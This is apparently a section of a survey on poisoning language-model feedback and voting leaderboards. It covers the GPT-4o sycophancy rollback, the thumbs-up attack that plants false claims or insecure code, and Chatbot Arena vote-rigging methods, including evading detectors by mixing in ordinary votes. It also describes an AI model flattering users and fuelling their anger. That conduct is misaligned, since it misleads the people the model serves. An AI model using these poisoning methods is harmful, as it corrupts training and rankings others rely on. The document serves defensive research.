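In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift.

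OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the effects of several changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one. If user ratings raise the flattering answer's score by 0.3 points and another change raises it by 0.3, neither reverses the order alone, but together they do. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery wherever the order has reversed. OpenAI published neither the weight of the new user-rating signal nor the result of training without it, so the signal's contribution is uncertain.

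No attacker took part, so the poisoning rate was zero. The thresholds in earlier sections all assume that the honest majority wants what the developer wants, but many honest users here apparently didn't. Users may also sincerely like answers that break the developer's rules. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case from real chat logs in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a model to ignore its safety training.

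OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs ratings, which were positive. But ratings that favour flattery during training will also favour it in a test. No test measured sycophancy directly. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted well.

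An attacker would find it much harder to change the overall pattern of ratings than this episode might suggest. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and half a percent of that is 2.5 million people. An attacker could more realistically target a subject that hardly anyone else rates.

### Planting a claim with thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot user can't write the answers that the developer trains on, so they can give a false claim a thumbs-up only if the model makes it. The same obstacle probably protected PPO in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker gets around it by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewarding it for choosing the false one. The false statement comes up often enough to reward but not so often that the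 model has nothing left to learn. In the PPO calculation, the factor $h(1-h)$ was likewise largest when the model gave the bad answer half the time.

The researchers simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They trained it with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad. In the main runs, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset on other subjects. They then asked the model about the planted claim without the instruction to choose at random. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer, first when it had to pick one of two options and then when it answered freely.

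| What the attacker planted | Training method | Two options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal is real | KTO | 65%, up from 5% | no clear effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | no clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| A made-up animal is real | DPO | 11% | 5% |

A simpler version of the attack led the model to pick the false option 51% of the time for the made-up animal. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model no longer favoured the truth but hadn't learned the falsehood either.

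The gap between the last two columns matters more. When the model answered freely, it reverted to its earlier answers, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to change which familiar behavior a model uses than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

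The paper also describes the DPO results as comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below 65%. The data and prompts were the same, so the training method seems to matter a good deal, at least with these settings.

For the false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect. With 10,000 clean ratings added, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. This agrees with the earlier argument about dilution, since the clean ratings were about other subjects and hardly opposed the false claim. On a live service, many people would ask about the stock market and some would mark down false answers, but almost nobody would ask about an animal that doesn't exist.

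One person could easily produce 100 such ratings with about 150 prompts, since Zephyr repeated the false statement in 68% of attempts. However, only ratings that reach training affect the model. If a developer trains on a random 1% of all ratings, the attacker would need to submit 10,000 to get 100 into training, and a limit on ratings per account could become an obstacle. The experiment had no such sampling, no filters and no other users with opinions about the claim. It shows that ordinary access can be enough to influence a model, but not that one person has done this to a commercial chatbot.

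### How many votes move a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model.

A leaderboard gives each language model one score, whereas a reward model scores individual answers and then shapes what a language model learns. But each leaderboard vote compares answers, and people have used these votes as preference data. More than 100,000 of the votes are public, along with the prompts and answers. The leaderboard is also the best-studied example of how much influence a given number of public votes can have.

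To rig the ranking, an attacker must first work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using a simple classifier that counts words. They then simulated an attacker who votes for a target model whenever it appears, and added those votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

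| Move | Hostile votes | Share of all votes | Share of the target's votes | Pairs the attacker had to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st place | 696 | 0.04% | 3.4% | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 0.18% | 6.2% | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 0.02% | 13% | 24,000 |

As in attacks on a single subject, the attacker's local share, meaning their share of votes involving the target, is much higher than their share of all votes. That local share is still far below the 29% needed to overturn a 70% majority, because neighbouring models on the leaderboard are often nearly tied. Huang and colleagues say that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include one-place moves that took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

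An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most of their effort, so Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, had theirs vote on every pair. The formula fits all the scores together, so a vote against a close rival helps the target even when the target isn't in the pair. With 20,000 new pairs, equal to a little over 1% of the existing votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker acted only on pairs that included the target. One model gained five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new pairs. Hostile votes on some responses can similarly change a reward model's scores for others.

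Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by no more than about one place, but this is weak evidence that honest votes don't dilute the attack, because it increased the total number of votes by only about 6%. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, varied the size of the dataset and found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion. Honest votes dilute this attack because they all affect the same few dozen scores. With about 100,000 votes on 55 models, changing fewer than 2,000 was enough to move many models up two or three places.

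Fleisig and colleagues also changed models' rankings without any dishonest votes. Their attacker votes sincerely but asks questions in an area where the target model does well. Adding at most 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Removing dishonest votes would not help, because every vote is correct for its prompt and only the mix of prompts is skewed. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. In a preference dataset, however, an attacker could then gain influence by filling a small group that few honest users contribute to.

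### Looking for votes that don't fit

Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for spotting malicious users. The developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. In January 2025, they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

Huang and colleagues tried to detect malicious voters by testing whether a user's votes were too unlikely for an ordinary visitor. The test caught an attacker who voted at random on pairs that did not include the target, but not one who followed the public ranking on those pairs. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose the second attacker too, because their votes would follow the false scores. Larger alterations would make detection easier but the published ranking less accurate.

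Min and colleagues evaded the same kind of test by mixing in ordinary votes. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were ordinary, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

They also tried discarding individual votes against a strong favourite, which doesn't require knowing who cast them. Even when the filter removed every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their attacks still moved the target model up six or seven places. Like other forms of trimming, this filter discards honest minority votes.

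### Judging users by their whole record

A user's record is more informative than a single rating. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, just after Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample of its conversations to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The share of users who were trolls could be lower if a few people sent most of the rude messages, and a rude message isn't necessarily an attempt to corrupt training.

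For a controlled test, the researchers simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half of them were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, which makes 40% of all labels wrong. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. The researchers trained a small classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and looked for labels that disagreed with its predictions. They could then discard those labels, the users who disagreed too often, or both.

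| Method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspect labels | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspect users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard suspect users, then suspect labels from the rest | 12% | 28% |
| Discard exactly the troll data | 8% | 5% |

Removing users alone did worse than removing labels because even a troll gives some correct labels, and the dataset was too small to waste them. Combining the two worked best against ordinary trolls, and with no trolls it raised the error only from 4% to 5%. On the BlenderBot conversations, a method that took a user's other messages into account was also better at finding bad messages than one that judged each message separately. That test did not measure whether removing the bad messages improved a chatbot.

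Gaslight trolls send only subtly unsafe messages and always label them safe. Every filter in the table made the results worse, and none that the researchers tried did better than leaving the data unfiltered. They suspect that one reason is the lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. Trolls then supply close to 100% of the labels on those messages, as an attacker does with a secret trigger, so the classifier learns the wrong label and doesn't flag the messages as suspicious. The classifier, from 2022 and with 128 million parameters, may have missed unsafe messages that a current model would detect, but a better model still can't detect whether a vote on a matter of taste is sincere.

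Ju and colleagues relied on having about ten messages from each user, but an attacker who opens a new account for each rating never builds up such a record.

### From a share of accounts to a price

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many fake identities. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (2025) lists CAPTCHAs, phone verification and checks on behaviour as ways to deter it. If accounts are free and unlimited, no tolerable fraction gives any protection. For example, if a method withstands up to 40% hostile accounts and there are 1,000 honest ones, an attacker can exceed the limit by opening 667 accounts.

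The vote-counting formula can turn the fraction into a price. Suppose that $H$ honest users give an average of $v$ ratings each on a subject, and that a share $p$ of those ratings favours the better answer. An attacker has to add $Hv(2p-1)$ ratings to cancel the lead. If each account costs $c$ and the developer counts at most $m$ ratings from it, the attack costs about

$$c\,\frac{Hv(2p-1)}{m}.$$

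In the table, $p$ is 70% and each honest user submits two ratings. The prices per account are illustrative, though $100 matches what AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid.

| Honest users on the subject | Ratings counted per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no limit | 1 | $1 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 17 | $17 | $1,700 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 401 | $401 | $40,100 |
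| 50 | 2 | 21 | $21 | $2,100 |

A rate limit helps most when it is close to what ordinary users do. With a limit of 50, each fake account has 25 times the influence of an average honest user. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary users' activity, for example the median, but a limit at the median would discard some ratings from up to half of honest users. With a cap on each contributor's influence, such as Tournesol's, the attacker also has to pay for more accounts to move a score further. Identity checks raise $c$ and take honest people little effort, because they already have an email address or phone number. As the last row shows, a subject that few honest people rate is still cheap to attack.

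For the leaderboard, Huang and colleagues add up the cost of accounts, actions and the classifier that recognises the target. With no defences, one account is enough and the classifier costs $440. If each account were limited to 50 pairs, the attacker who had to open 45,000 pairs to reach first place would need 900 accounts, which cost $900 at $1 each and $90,000 at $100 each. If the site also refused repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the classifier for each new prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate this at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 in total. Refusing repeated prompts fails as a defence if the target's answers are easy to recognise on any prompt, as they would be for an attacker who owns the model and has hidden a statistical watermark in its text.

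A developer can also look for accounts that behave alike, but an attacker can make fake accounts behave differently from one another. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this with hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. One defence ignored participants whose contributions were too similar. It kept the model accurate when 60% of the participants were fake, as long as the fakes were identical. The defence failed once each fake added random noise, because the fakes then looked less alike than the honest hospitals, which had all learned from similar patients. Honest raters who agree about good answers could be mistaken for colluding accounts for the same reason. The paper's remedy is to check identities before anyone can take part.

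Identity checks also change who takes part. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, and some may stop asking about sensitive subjects, which would leave fewer honest votes on those subjects.

Identity checks also don't stop an attacker from paying real people to use their own accounts, which Huang and colleagues regard as almost impossible to prevent. If opening and judging a pair takes a minute, 45,000 pairs take 750 hours, or $7,500 at $10 an hour. That is much less than the $90,000 that 900 fake accounts would cost at $100 each, so beyond a certain point stricter identity checks no longer raise the price of an attack. The attacker would still have to find 900 people willing to cast 50 votes each, and any of them might reveal the scheme.
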